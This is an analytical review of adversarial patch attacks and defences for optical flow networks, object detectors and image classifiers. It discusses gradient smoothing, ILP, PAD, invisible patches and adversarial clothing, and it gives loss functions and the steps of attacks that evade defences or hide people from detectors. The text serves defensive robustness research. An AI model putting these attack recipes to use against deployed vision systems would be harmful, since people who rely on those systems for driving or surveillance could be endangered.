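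loss = average cosine similarity + α · ‖∇P‖

Here P is the patch and ‖∇P‖ is the size of its image gradients. The attack on ILP uses the patch's second derivatives instead. Lowering the first term reverses the flow, while lowering the second makes the patch smoother. This can bring the patch's blocks below the threshold, so that the defence stops marking them. Their pixels then reach the network again, and the attack can optimise them to reverse the flow.

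### Results on seven flow networks

Scheurer and colleagues tested three older networks (FlowNetC, SpyNet and PWCNet), three that were then the state of the art (RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer) and FlowNetCRobust, a modified FlowNetC. They trained patches 100 pixels wide on KITTI footage, placing them at random positions with small rotations and changes in size, and evaluated them on KITTI scenes with known true flow. They trained four patches for each combination of optimiser settings and kept the combination that did the most damage on average.

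To score an attack, they ran each network, with its defence in place, on the same frames with and without the patch, and averaged the distance between the two predictions over all pixels outside the patch. A low average distance, or shift, means that the patch changed little. They left out the patch's own area because the correct flow there is debatable. It could be zero, since the patch does not move, or it could be the movement of the scene behind the patch.

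The table gives the shift in pixels. The standard attack optimises the patch on the undefended network, and the adaptive attack optimises it against the defence named in the row.

| Defence | Attack | FlowNetC | FlowNetCRobust | SpyNet | PWCNet | RAFT | GMA | FlowFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 73.74 | 1.78 | 1.48 | 2.17 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gradient smoothing | Standard | 3.75 | 2.97 | 3.97 | 3.34 | 1.45 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
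| Gradient smoothing | Adaptive | 23.36 | 3.27 | 4.05 | 4.13 | 1.46 | 1.60 | 1.67 |
| ILP | Standard | 4.66 | 3.11 | 3.34 | 3.29 | 1.43 | 0.99 | 1.41 |
| ILP | Adaptive | 55.26 | 3.25 | 3.36 | 4.25 | 1.49 | 1.51 | 1.81 |

The results for FlowNetC resemble those for classifiers. Both defences cut the shift from the standard attack by more than 90 per cent. The adaptive attack raised the remaining shift about sixfold with gradient smoothing and twelvefold with ILP. FlowNetC was still less disturbed with gradient smoothing than with no defence, although a stronger attack might narrow the gap.

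The strength of the adaptive attack depended heavily on the optimiser. In the search for good settings against FlowNetC with gradient smoothing, IFGSM reached a shift of 22.64, while ordinary gradient descent never got above 3.98. Against ILP, their best results were 57.46 and 11.55, respectively. The very small weight that Scheurer and colleagues gave the penalty, α = 10⁻⁸, probably explains the difference. IFGSM uses only the sign of the slope, so where the first term of the loss has a slope of exactly zero, the penalty alone decides the direction and the pixel moves by a full step. Gradient descent moves each pixel in proportion to the slope, so a penalty this small would hardly move it. Step size also mattered, and IFGSM with its largest steps got no further than 4.61 against gradient smoothing.

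Adaptive patches optimised with gradient descent caused a shift of about 4, much the same as patches made without knowledge of the defence. A researcher who tried only gradient descent could easily have concluded that gradient smoothing protects FlowNetC against adaptive attacks.

FlowNetC is also an unusually easy target. Schrodi, Saikia and Brox traced its weakness to the layer that matches features of the first frame with features of the second in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021). Each feature depends on a region of only 31 by 31 pixels. Inside a patch with a repeating pattern, many such regions match equally well, and later layers spread the resulting errors over the image. A patch of black and white stripes, drawn by hand without optimisation, raised FlowNetC's endpoint error from 11.50 to 46.12 pixels at the worst position in the image.

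Schrodi and colleagues then enlarged the regions to 103 by 103 pixels and improved the training, which produced FlowNetCRobust. The same striped patch raised this network's error only from 9.95 to 13.08. In the tests by Scheurer and colleagues, its shift without any defence was 1.78, far lower than FlowNetC's with either defence. The standard attack on an undefended network already targets the complete system, so this result does not depend on the attacker being unaware of a defence.

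### Damage to clean frames

For the other six networks, both defences increased the shift, even under the standard attack. With RAFT, gradient smoothing raised it from 0.33 to 1.45. The adaptive patches for RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer contained a lot of fine noise, which was also puzzling because the loss penalised it and both defences are designed to detect it.

Part of the explanation is that both defences raised the endpoint error of every network even on KITTI frames without a patch. With gradient smoothing, RAFT's error rose from 0.63 to 1.42 pixels, GMA's from 0.61 to 1.55 and SpyNet's from 24.03 to 25.15. ILP did slightly less damage, raising RAFT's error to 1.36. Scheurer and colleagues observe that the errors of accurate networks rose more. This is true in proportion, since gradient smoothing more than doubled the errors of RAFT and GMA but raised SpyNet's by less than 5%. In pixels,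 however, RAFT's increase of 0.79 under gradient smoothing was the smallest of the seven networks.

RAFT's starting error may make it look more accurate than it is. Schrodi and colleagues measured an error of 5.86 pixels for RAFT on KITTI, so Scheurer and colleagues probably used a version that its developers had trained on KITTI scenes. Gradient smoothing also raised RAFT's error on Spring, a collection of detailed computer-rendered scenes, from 0.29 to 0.66.

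A classifier can still recognise a dog when the defences remove some texture, but a flow network has to match every part of one frame with the next, and it uses that texture to do so.

### The checkerboard test

Scheurer and colleagues suspected that the noisy patches affected the defence but hardly affected the network. On a clean frame, gradient smoothing blackens textured areas all over the scene. When the frame contains a very noisy patch, the smoothing blackens the patch instead, so the rest of the frame survives and the predicted flow changes.

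The rescaling step causes this. A very sharp contrast in the patch lowers the rescaled gradients everywhere else, so blocks of natural texture fall below the threshold.

To test the idea, they made a checkerboard patch by hand, with the sharpest possible contrasts and no optimisation against any network. The table shows its effect on RAFT, with all values in pixels. The "attacked" columns show results for the standard attack on the undefended network and for an adaptive attack designed for each defended network.

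| RAFT with | Endpoint error, no patch | Endpoint error, attacked | Endpoint error, checkerboard | Shift, attacked | Shift, checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Gradient smoothing | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 1.46 | 1.45 |
| ILP | 1.36 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1.49 | 1.53 |

The checkerboard barely affected undefended RAFT. With gradient smoothing in place, it produced a shift of 1.45, almost exactly the same as the optimised adaptive patch, so the optimisation added almost nothing against RAFT. GMA and FlowFormer gave similar results. FlowNetC differed because a patch can disrupt its flow over most of the image, which outweighs any change in what the defence erases.

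### Stability and accuracy

Unexpectedly, the patches made defended RAFT more accurate. With ILP, its endpoint error in the table fell from 1.36 pixels on clean frames to 0.68 under the adaptive attack, below the 0.80 of undefended RAFT under the standard attack. Measured by the shift, however, ILP made RAFT more than four times as vulnerable.

The conflict arises because the shift is the distance between the flow predicted with and without an attack, which doesn't measure accuracy. Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022) proposed this distance as a measure of robustness in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*. They deliberately left out the true flow, arguing that accuracy and robustness probably hinder each other and need separate measures, and that the true flow of an altered pair of frames can't be determined in general. Oei, Schmalfuss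 and colleagues (2025) use a similar measure for noise and bad weather in *RobustSpring*, and state that a good score means stability, not accuracy. A network that returned the same flow for every input would get a perfect score even though its predictions would be useless.

The shift also counts an improvement as harm. If a patch led the defended network to predict the true flow, the shift over the same pixels would equal the network's error on the clean frame. For RAFT with gradient smoothing, that error is 1.42, close to the shifts of 1.45 and 1.46. The claim that the defences harm RAFT's robustness is therefore correct under the chosen definition, but a reader could easily take it to mean that patches damage the flow more when RAFT is defended. The endpoint errors for ILP contradict that reading.

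Those endpoint errors are not evidence that ILP works either, because the attack was optimised to change the flow, not to increase its distance from the ground truth. Even without an attack, ILP gives RAFT an error of 1.36, well above the 0.80 that the standard attack causes on undefended RAFT. An attacker who wanted inaccurate flow from RAFT with ILP would therefore not need to alter the frames.

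Even if every attacker used the patches in the table, ILP would rarely be worth using. It raises RAFT's error by 0.73 pixels on clean frames and lowers it by 0.12 pixels on attacked ones, so it reduces the average error only if more than about 86 per cent of frames contain a patch.

Milder settings might have suited RAFT better than the ones tuned on FlowNetC, but the standard attack raised undefended RAFT's error by only 0.17 pixels on average, so even a perfect repair could recover no more than that. But when Schrodi and colleagues placed their striped patch at the worst position in each image, the error of their version of RAFT rose from 5.86 to 8.69.

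### Other scenes

The results on KITTI largely held on Spring and on HD1K, which is real footage, but not on Sintel and Driving, two older collections of computer-rendered scenes. In one version of Driving, RAFT's shift fell from 4.74 under the standard attack without a defence to 3.28 under the adaptive attack with ILP. FlowFormer's fell from 4.10 to 3.25, while PWCNet's rose from 7.30 to 8.24. So the paper's summary, that the defences harm every network except FlowNetC, is too broad for these scenes.

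Scheurer and colleagues link the difference to image statistics. Very sharp contrasts tail off evenly in the older rendered scenes but not in the other three collections. On Sintel and Driving, the defences changed the flow only a little on clean frames and mostly affected attacked frames, as their designers had intended. The side effects were worst on camera footage and realistic rendering, which are closest to what a car or robot would record.

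Scheurer and colleagues think a defence could work if it did not spoil clean frames, since ILP restored nearly normal flow when the checkerboard was present. One alternative is to detect patches without relying on image contrast. *Spatially Constrained Adversarial Attack Detection and Localization in the Representation Space* proposes SADL, a detector that looks for patches in the features of a flow network's inner layers and needs no training of its own.

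## Gradient smoothing in a 2025 benchmark of object detectors

Gradient smoothing has worked better for object detectors than for most flow networks, at least against attackers who do not account for it. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "person" and a confidence score. In a hiding attack, someone carries or wears a patch so that the detector misses them. An appearing attack makes the detector output a box for a person or object that is not there.

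Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared eleven defences on eleven detectors. They made 94 patches with 13 attack methods. Eight methods produced one patch per detector, 88 in total, and the other five produced the remaining six. They applied each patch to 1,000 photographs, and in the hiding attacks they placed it on every labelled person. The attacker had full access to the detector but optimised the patch with no defence in place, so the main comparison does not test attacks adapted to the defences.

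Two of the eleven defences are certified, and the other nine are supported only by experiments. Those nine include gradient smoothing and PAD ("patch-agnostic defense"), which Jing, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024.

### Average precision

A detector can miss people or report people who are not there, so a single accuracy figure is not enough. Researchers usually count a predicted box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover together. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real people it finds. Accepting boxes with lower confidence tends to raise recall and lower precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

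Suppose a set of photographs contains four people, and the detector returns four boxes. In order of confidence, they are correct, correct, wrong and correct. Precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 0.75. Each correct box adds a quarter to recall, and the person the detector missed adds nothing, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 4, or about 69 per cent. If a patch then hides the two people detected most confidently, the wrong box ranks above the one remaining correct box, and AP drops to 0.5 / 4, or 12.5 per cent.

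AP can make an attack look more dangerous than it is. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that a box around only the upper half of a pedestrian may count as a miss, although a car that relied on it would still brake.

### Results against attackers who ignored the defence

The table gives AP for people, in per cent. The "lowest" column shows each defence's worst result in the comparison.

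| Defence | What it looks for | Mean AP, patched | Lowest AP, patched | Mean AP, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.74 | | 92.70 |
| NutNet | Areas that a network trained on clean images reconstructs badly | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 |
| PAD | Areas unlike their surroundings in content and image quality | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 |
| NAPGuard | Patches, using a detector trained on examples | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 |
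| Gradient smoothing (modified) | Dense, sharp contrast | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 |
| Adyolo | Patches, as an extra class in a detector | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 |
| SAC | Patches, using a segmentation network trained on examples | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 |
| Jedi | Areas with highly varied pixel values | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activity inside the detector | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 |
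| DIFFender | Patches, using an image-generating diffusion model | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 |

Gradient smoothing ranked fourth of the nine defences and more than doubled the mean AP, though it was published in 2018 and needs no training. Four of the five defences ranked below it appeared in 2022 or later. It also worked against an appearing attack, cutting the AP of phantom people on the detector YOLOv2 from 35.43 to 3.13.

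Gradient smoothing lowered the score on clean images by 6.06 points, the second-largest drop in the table. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the defence treating parts of the background as patches. Results varied widely from patch to patch. On the detector RetinaNet, mean AP was 75.78 with gradient smoothing, but the most damaging patch reduced AP to 42.87.

The lowest figure, 29.55, is for the detector DDETR, which averaged only 4.56 without a defence, so gradient smoothing still helped there. The true worst case may be lower, because the comparison seems to leave out some of the 94 patches. In a separate test with AdvCloak, a rectangular patch made for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, AP with gradient smoothing was 30.56, but the main comparison lists nothing below 48.67 for those two detectors.

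### Total variation loss and the modified defence

The benchmark tests a slightly modified version of the defence that Naseer and colleagues designed. According to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, smoothing no longer removes most current patches, because attackers optimise them with a total variation loss. Zheng and colleagues therefore kept the step that locates a patch by its contrast but replaced the darkening with the plain filling they used for other defences, such as setting every suspect pixel to black.

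Total variation measures how much a picture changes from pixel to pixel. A common version is

TV(p) = Σ √( (p(i+1, j) − p(i, j))² + (p(i, j+1) − p(i, j))² )

where p(i, j) is the brightness of the patch at column i and row j. An attacker who uses it minimises

E[ L(f(A(x, p, t)), y) ] + w · TV(p)

The first term is usually the detector's confidence that a person is present, averaged over images x and transformations t, and w sets how strongly the attacker prefers smooth patches.

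Attackers adopted the total variation term to make patches that would survive printing and filming, not to defeat gradient smoothing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), for instance, added it in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* so that their pattern would work better on real cloth. But total variation is the sum of the image gradient's size at each pixel, the same quantity that gradient smoothing averages over its blocks. Lowering a patch's total variation therefore weakens the signal that the defence detects.

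Suppose one row of pixels in a patch has brightness 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, and another has 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Both cover the same range, but neighbouring pixels differ by 0.6 in the first row and 0.2 in the second. If the sharpest edge in the picture has a gradient of 1, these differences are also the values of the rescaled gradient g. Blocks full of either pattern exceed the threshold of 0.1. With the original smoothing factor of 2.3, the defence turns the first pattern black but leaves the second with 54 per cent of its brightness, so the detector still receives it, whereas filling the blocks erases both patterns.

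The benchmark's figure of 71.58 therefore shows how well contrast locates a patch when a stronger method removes it. Jing and colleagues had tested the original smoothing, with larger blocks of 30 by 30 pixels, in their paper on PAD. The table gives AP in per cent. The noise patch covers 100 by 100 pixels in the corner of the image. The printable patches come from AdvPatch, an attack that uses total variation loss. Their figures are averages over three patches, and those for the natural-looking patches are averages over six.

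| Detector | Defence | Noise patch | Printable patches | Natural-looking patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | None | 3.84 | 55.92 | 65.20 |
| Faster R-CNN | Gradient smoothing | 96.06 | 78.34 | 70.40 |
| Faster R-CNN | PAD | 96.26 | 87.10 | 83.54 |
| YOLOv5s | None | 37.78 | 38.38 | 34.76 |
| YOLOv5s | Gradient smoothing | 91.37 | 48.89 | 43.20 |
| YOLOv5s | PAD | 93.03 | 84.06 | 62.94 |

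Gradient smoothing removed nearly all the effect of the noise patch but much less of the effect of the others. Against one of the printable patches, the defence made YOLOv5s perform worse, lowering its AP from 28.47 to 18.19. The noise patch is also an easier case because it sits in a corner, so removing it leaves everyone in the picture visible, whereas the other patches lie on people's bodies. Placement cannot fully explain the difference, because PAD did far better against the same printable patches.

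The original version also did less harm on clean images, lowering the AP of Faster R-CNN by only 0.12 points in this test, compared with 4.08 for the modified version in the benchmark. The two tests used different photographs and block sizes, but a method that blanks out harmless texture would be expected to lower AP more than one that dims it.

### Adding smoothness to the attack

For their adaptive test, Zheng and colleagues added patch smoothness to the attacker's loss, and the resulting patches got past gradient smoothing. They explain that some patches have sharp differences between pixels, but not every patch needs them. They show the size of the effect only in a chart, without giving the numbers. Scheurer and colleagues had used the same kind of penalty against flow networks two years earlier. The penalty favours patches that the defence does not mark at all, so it makes no difference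 that the modified version fills suspect areas instead of darkening them.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, did test gradient smoothing against an adaptive attack, but they placed it in front of adversarially trained detectors. The attacker computed loss gradients through the whole system. Under the AdvPatch attack, Faster R-CNN had an AP of 63.27 with both defences and 55.46 with adversarial training alone. For FCOS, another detector, the figures were 41.89 and 30.54. Gradient smoothing therefore added about 8 to 11 points, though several other combinations scored higher.

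Even that gain may be overstated, because Zhang and colleagues tested gradient smoothing against only the direct adaptive attack. They tried three adaptive attacks on their own defence, which also detects strong contrast. Without adversarial training, their defence had an AP of 71.68 under the direct attack, but 58.78 under an attack that kept the patch's pixel values within a narrow range so that the defence would not detect it. Nobody knows how gradient smoothing would have fared against such an attack in their set-up.

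### Natural-looking patches

Some patches in the benchmark look like ordinary pictures. The GNAP attack makes them with a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce realistic images. The attacker searches for an input to the model, rather than adjusting pixels directly, until it produces a picture of, say, a dog that also keeps the detector from finding the person wearing it. DM-NAP does the same with a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. Its example in the benchmark resembles a Pomeranian.

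Most defences achieved little against GNAP and DM-NAP. NAPGuard raised AP by 42.64 points against T-SEA, a conventional attack, but by only 7.78 against GNAP and 2.78 against DM-NAP. SAC raised AP by 12.22 points against T-SEA and by almost nothing against the other two.

The natural-looking patches are also much weaker attacks than T-SEA, so the gains from defending against them look smaller than they are. Without a defence, AP was 73.48 under GNAP and 71.23 under DM-NAP, compared with 36.57 under T-SEA. Detectors average 92.70 on clean images, so a defence could recover roughly 20 points from the natural-looking patches and 56 from T-SEA. NutNet recovered about 56 per cent of the loss from T-SEA, 37 per cent from GNAP and 47 per cent from DM-NAP, a fairly modest difference. NAPGuard recovered 76, 40 and 13 per cent respectively, so it does have more difficulty with the natural-looking patches.

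Zheng and colleagues found little difference in frequency content between natural-looking and conventional patches, which counts against the common explanation that defences miss natural-looking patches because they contain less high-frequency detail. They attribute the failures to data distribution, meaning that natural-looking patches differ as images from the ones that the defences learned to recognise. They measured this with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images using summaries of the features that a trained network extracts from them. For patches made against Faster R-CNN, the conventional T-SEA patches were at a distance of 57 from AdvPatch, also conventional, but 149 from GNAP and 155 from DM-NAP, which are natural-looking. Oddly, the natural-looking patches were also further from clean photographs than the conventional ones.

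Two further results fit this explanation. One conventional attack, TC-EGA, happened to produce patches for YOLOv2 that lay far from the others, and these also evaded NAPGuard and Adyolo. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their own, more varied collection, its AP against GNAP rose from 70.03 to 76.86. Against AdvCloak, which they had kept out of the training data, it rose from 4.17 to 71.29.

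The explanation applies best to defences that learn from examples. Gradient smoothing is not trained and responds only to contrast, and Zheng and colleagues leave it out of this comparison. Jing and colleagues used the GNAP method to produce the natural-looking patches in their test. Against these patches, the original gradient smoothing gained only about 5 points on Faster R-CNN and 8 on YOLOv5s. A patch can have an ordinary mix of frequencies overall and still lack the dense, sharp contrast that triggers the defence, or have just enough contrast for the defence to dim the patch but not remove it.

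### Why PAD seemed to withstand adaptive attacks

Zheng and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can get past most of the defences, but that defences are relatively robust if they have complex or random components or target properties common to all patches. Their main example of a complex defence is PAD, whose performance their adaptive attack hardly changed.

PAD looks for two signs that an area does not belong in the picture. The first is low mutual information between neighbouring small windows, which means that the pixel values in one reveal little about those in the next. This is the case for a window of patch beside a window of coat, but not for two windows of brick wall. For the second, PAD recompresses the image as a JPEG and records how much each pixel changes, since a pasted area often has a different compression history from the rest. It averages the two resulting maps, keeps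 the highest fifth of the scores and cleans up the shapes. SAM, a general-purpose model, then divides the image into regions, and PAD blacks out every region that lies more than half inside the marked area.

An attacker cannot directly compute a loss gradient through PAD, because its counting, rounding and thresholds break the gradient. Zheng and colleagues write that SAM's gradients cannot be traced, and that this makes an adaptive attack hard to optimise. They instead constrained the patch to resemble its surroundings in content and quality, to try to weaken the signs that PAD uses.

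There is a reasonable case for their conclusion. The attack on gradient smoothing worked in the same way, by suppressing the sign that the defence relies on, and it succeeded. But if a patch has to differ from its surroundings to fool the detector, suppressing that difference will also weaken the attack. The defence would then be robust because it relies on a property that attackers cannot give up. Zheng and colleagues make this argument explicitly for Jedi and Zmask. PAD also does well against patches it was not designed around. *DisPatch* (2025) tested it on photographs of real printed patches that make detectors report nonexistent objects, and found it the best of the existing defences when the attacker wanted the detector to report a particular object.

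PAD's slowness also makes it harder to attack. It takes about 30 seconds per image, so an attack that runs it 10,000 times would need three and a half days on one machine. This would discourage some attackers, though others could spread the work over many machines. The delay also makes PAD too slow for a car or a surveillance camera, which limits the usefulness of its robustness.

But when a defence's gradients are hard to use, a failed attack proves little, because obfuscated gradients also make attacks fail. The penalty used against gradient smoothing was smooth, easy to compute and closely tied to the quantity that the defence measures. The constraint used against PAD was only a rough substitute for its two maps, and it was hard to satisfy because a single patch had to match the surroundings of every person in every photograph. The comparison may therefore reflect how easy each defence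 was to attack with this method rather than how many harmful patches exist for each.

Zheng and colleagues do not report trying several stronger attacks on PAD. One is BPDA, which Chiang and colleagues had used to break the watermarking defence. Like PAD, that defence ends by blacking out what it has found. An attacker could also replace PAD's pixel counts and thresholds with smooth approximations, or search without gradients, as Yang and colleagues did against gradient smoothing. By Zheng and colleagues' account, PAD was not among the five defences whose original papers discussed an adaptive attack, so they had no earlier attack to build on.

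Experiments with printed patches suggest another way to attack PAD. It did worse than many of the other defences in these tests because it tended to mistake people for patches and black them out. A person who is blacked out goes undetected, just as if the patch had fooled the detector. An attacker could therefore design a patch that PAD finds easily, as long as PAD removes the wearer along with it.

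Some attackers may not need to adapt. Cao and colleagues made patches without regard to PAD and measured the share of images in which at least one pedestrian had no overlapping box. On high-resolution driving scenes from the KITTI collection, this share rose from 38.37 per cent without PAD to 50.68 per cent with it. On three other driving collections, PAD raised or lowered the share by 3 to 6 percentage points. It often missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and it sometimes blacked out buildings instead.

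DIFFender is the example of a random defence. Zheng and colleagues argue that the randomness of its diffusion model makes an adaptive attack harder to train, and *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), a paper on DIFFender itself, gives the same reason. But attackers usually counter randomness by averaging loss gradients over many runs, and *DRIFT* (2025) includes this method in its own adaptive tests. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found that most of the random input transformations they examined had too little randomness to withstand even ordinary attacks. Their result does not settle the matter for diffusion models, which are much slower to attack in this way. However, Zheng and colleagues only repeated the adaptive attack from DIFFender's original paper instead of designing a stronger one. DIFFender also had the lowest mean AP of the nine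 defences against patches made without knowledge of the defence, so an adaptive attack had less protection to remove.

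## Invisible patches and patterned clothing

The watermarking defence was a response to attacks that Hayes describes as visible to people but confined to a small region of the image. Naseer and colleagues tested gradient smoothing on the same kind of attack, with patches covering at most about a tenth of the image. Two attacks from 2025 each drop one of these conditions. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) keeps the patch in one square but makes it hard to see. The clothing study by Zhang and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its total variation term, leaves the pattern visible but spreads it over a shirt and trousers.

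### How IAP hides a patch

In an invisible adversarial patch (IAP) attack, the attacker has white-box access to a classifier and wants it to output a particular wrong label. The attacker first chooses where in the image to put the square patch. A good place is one that the classifier relies on, so that a small change has a large effect, and where people are unlikely to notice the change.

Dutta and Zhang measure how much the classifier relies on each pixel with a Grad-CAM map for the correct label, J. They estimate how sensitive the human eye is at each pixel as

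S = 1 / (σ + c)

where σ is the variation in brightness around the pixel and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. People notice changes in fur or gravel less than changes on a plain wall, so S is low where σ is high. The attack computes the variation horizontally and vertically and bases σ on the smaller of the two. Across the edge of a door frame, brightness jumps from left to right but hardly changes from top to bottom. The smaller value is therefore low, and the attack avoids the frame, where a change would show.

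For each possible position of the square, the attack adds up J/S over the pixels inside it, then picks the position with the highest total. In a photograph of a dog, for example, the smooth nose might have a J of 0.8 and a σ of 0.1, and the shaggy flank a J of 0.5 and a σ of 0.3. Ignoring c, each pixel scores 0.08 on the nose and 0.15 on the flank. The attack therefore places the patch on the flank, although the classifier relies more on the nose.

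The patch starts out as the original pixels in that square. The attacker then adjusts them to minimise

w₁ · CE(target label) − w₂ · CE(correct label) + w₃ · D

CE is the usual classification loss for a label, D is the average change to the patch's pixels weighted by S, and the three weights are the attacker's to set. Each step averages the loss gradient over the red, green and blue channels and applies the result, ḡ, to all three:

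p ← p · (1 − η · ḡ / S)

η sets the step size. Multiplying all three channels by the same factor makes the pixel lighter or darker but keeps its hue. A factor of 1.1 turns a brown pixel with values of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20 into a lighter brown with 0.66, 0.44 and 0.22. Dividing by S makes the steps larger in textured areas. The attack stops when the classifier's confidence in the target label reaches 90 per cent, or after 1,000 steps.

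Dutta and Zhang showed pairs of clean and attacked images to 28 people with a background in machine learning. The participants picked out the attacked image in 4.2 per cent of the IAP pairs and 94.5 per cent of the pairs from MPGD, an ordinary iterative attack that is confined to the square and changes no pixel by more than 16 brightness levels out of 255.

### Six defences against patches that ignored them

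Dutta and Zhang tested their patches against the defences using the classifier ResNet-50, with "toaster" as the target label. The patches measured 84 by 84 pixels and covered 14 per cent of the image. They made every patch on the undefended classifier and only then passed the images through the defences, so none of the attacks was adaptive.

The table gives the percentage of images labelled "toaster". LPIPS measures visible difference using the features of trained networks, and 0 means no difference. "Google Patch" is the attack by Brown and colleagues, and GDPA uses a network to generate patches that it blends into the picture. Jujutsu, the only defence not described earlier, also starts from a saliency map but repaints the suspected area with a generative network.

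| Attack | LPIPS | No defence | Watermarking defence | Jedi | Jujutsu | SAC | DIFFender | DiffPAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Patch | 0.74 | 99.1 | 1.4 | 46.8 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 35.5 | 33.2 |
| LaVAN | 0.78 | 100.0 | 54.0 | 50.9 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 53.2 | 39.8 |
| GDPA | 0.57 | 93.7 | 1.3 | 67.1 | 94.0 | 7.4 | 57.0 | 52.1 |
| MPGD | 0.24 | 97.8 | 79.0 | 68.2 | 95.1 | 11.6 | 95.7 | 92.1 |
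| IAP | 0.12 | 99.5 | 89.8 | 78.6 | 99.8 | 100 | 99.8 | 98.6 |

The watermarking defence stopped nearly all the Google patches but only about one in ten of the IAP patches. SAC stopped most patches from every other attack but none of the IAP patches. The IAP patches' 100 per cent success rate against SAC is slightly higher than their rate with no defence, so the table may count only patches that had worked without a defence.

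Jedi did best against IAP, though nearly four in five patches still got past it. Jedi looks for areas with highly varied pixel values, and IAP puts its patches in such areas, so Jedi's result may be partly coincidence.

These rates count successful attacks, not images restored to their correct label. Hayes had restored only about half of the images with somewhat smaller toaster patches, so the classifier may still have given some other wrong label in many of the 98.6 per cent of cases where the Google patch failed here.

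A patch's visibility to people does not explain the watermarking defence's results very well. LaVAN patches are the most conspicuous in the table, and more than half of them got past the defence. GDPA patches are less conspicuous, and almost none did. MPGD patches were obvious to the people in the study, yet 79.0 per cent of them succeeded. The defence relies on finding concentrated influence on the label, and an attacker can reduce that concentration and the patch's visibility independently, though IAP reduces both.

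Dutta and Zhang did not test gradient smoothing, and its effect on IAP is hard to predict. Attackers who use total variation loss make their patches smooth, whereas IAP hides its changes in existing texture, where gradient smoothing acts. The IAP loss does not penalise contrast between neighbouring pixels, and Dutta and Zhang list as a limitation that single pixels can be unnaturally bright or dark beside their neighbours. Gradient smoothing might therefore darken many of these patches, but they lie on parts of the image that the classifier relies on, so darkening them could still cause a misclassification.

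### Where the saliency map peaks

Dutta and Zhang also checked whether IAP patches draw the classifier's attention, as Brown and colleagues had argued patches do. They found the highest point of the Grad-CAM map on each attacked image, and it lay outside the patch in 70.07 per cent of cases, averaged over four classifiers. The figure ranged from 53.70 per cent for ResNet-50 to 81.30 per cent for the larger of two Swin Transformers.

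The defence test also uses ResNet-50 as its classifier, so the peak fell inside the patch in 46.3 per cent of cases there. Some of these peaks may have nothing to do with the attacker's changes, because the attack puts patches where the map for the correct label is already high. Dutta and Zhang do not report how often the peak lay in that square before the attack.

If the two results cover the same images, at least 36 per cent of the patches contained the peak and still got past the watermarking defence (89.8 + 46.3 − 100). The peak's position is therefore a poor guide to whether the defence will work. The defence computes its map differently and searches it for a dense cluster, which can be missing even when the map's highest point is inside the patch.

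The 89.8 per cent success rate is stronger evidence against the assumption about clusters than the earlier attacks were. Hayes's scattered pixels escaped the defence only by spreading over much of the image, and Chiang and colleagues defeated it with solid patches optimised against it. IAP patches are solid squares, and the attacker did not need to know that the defence existed.

Large patches made the attack easier. Dutta and Zhang got the larger Swin Transformer, without a defence, to assign the target label to 99.4 per cent of images when the patch covered 14 per cent of the picture, and to 72.2 per cent when it covered 2 per cent. Smaller patches were also more visible, because the attacker had to fit the same influence into fewer pixels. Dutta and Zhang give no results against the defences for the smaller sizes.

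Invisibility of this kind mainly suits digital images, because a printed patch cannot start from the pixels behind it, which change with the viewpoint. For their physical test, Dutta and Zhang started from a picture of a sticker and counted any wrong label as a success. The printed patches succeeded on 70 per cent of photographs on average, but the test covered only five kinds of object, with five photographs of each. As Hayes points out, an attacker who uploads a file need not stay inside a square, so IAP is better evidence of what the defences detect than of a likely attack.

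### From a larger patch to a set of clothes

Zhang and colleagues first tested how patch size affects feature norm clipping (FNC), a defence that limits how strongly any part of an image can activate a detector's inner layers. They placed a square patch on each person, with sides one fifth as long as the diagonal of the person's bounding box, and enlarged it in steps until the sides were one and a half times their original length. For a box 100 pixels wide and 240 tall, the side grows from 52 to 78 pixels, and the patch from about 11 to 25 per cent of the box.

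At the original patch size, FNC kept average precision (AP) above 53 per cent even when the attacker optimised the patch against it, compared with 37.30 per cent without a defence. At the largest size, the adaptive patch reduced AP to about the level of the undefended detector. The attacker could adjust the same number of pixels at every size, so the drop came from the larger area the patch covered. AP stayed above 60 per cent at every size against patches made on the undefended detector, so testing without an adaptive attack would not have revealed this weakness.

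Few people could carry a board that size without attracting attention, so Zhang and colleagues turned to clothing. They optimised a flat picture, the texture, which a renderer wraps around the shirt and trousers of a three-dimensional model of a person. The renderer shows the model from many angles against photographs of real scenes. Its calculations are differentiable, so the attacker can trace a detector's confidence back to each pixel of the fabric. In outline, the attacker minimises

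Σₖ E[ confidence of detector k in R(T, v, b) ] + w · TV(T)

where T is the texture, R the renderer, v the viewing angle, b the background and TV the total variation term. During optimisation, random changes in brightness and random warping imitate lighting and the way cloth deforms.

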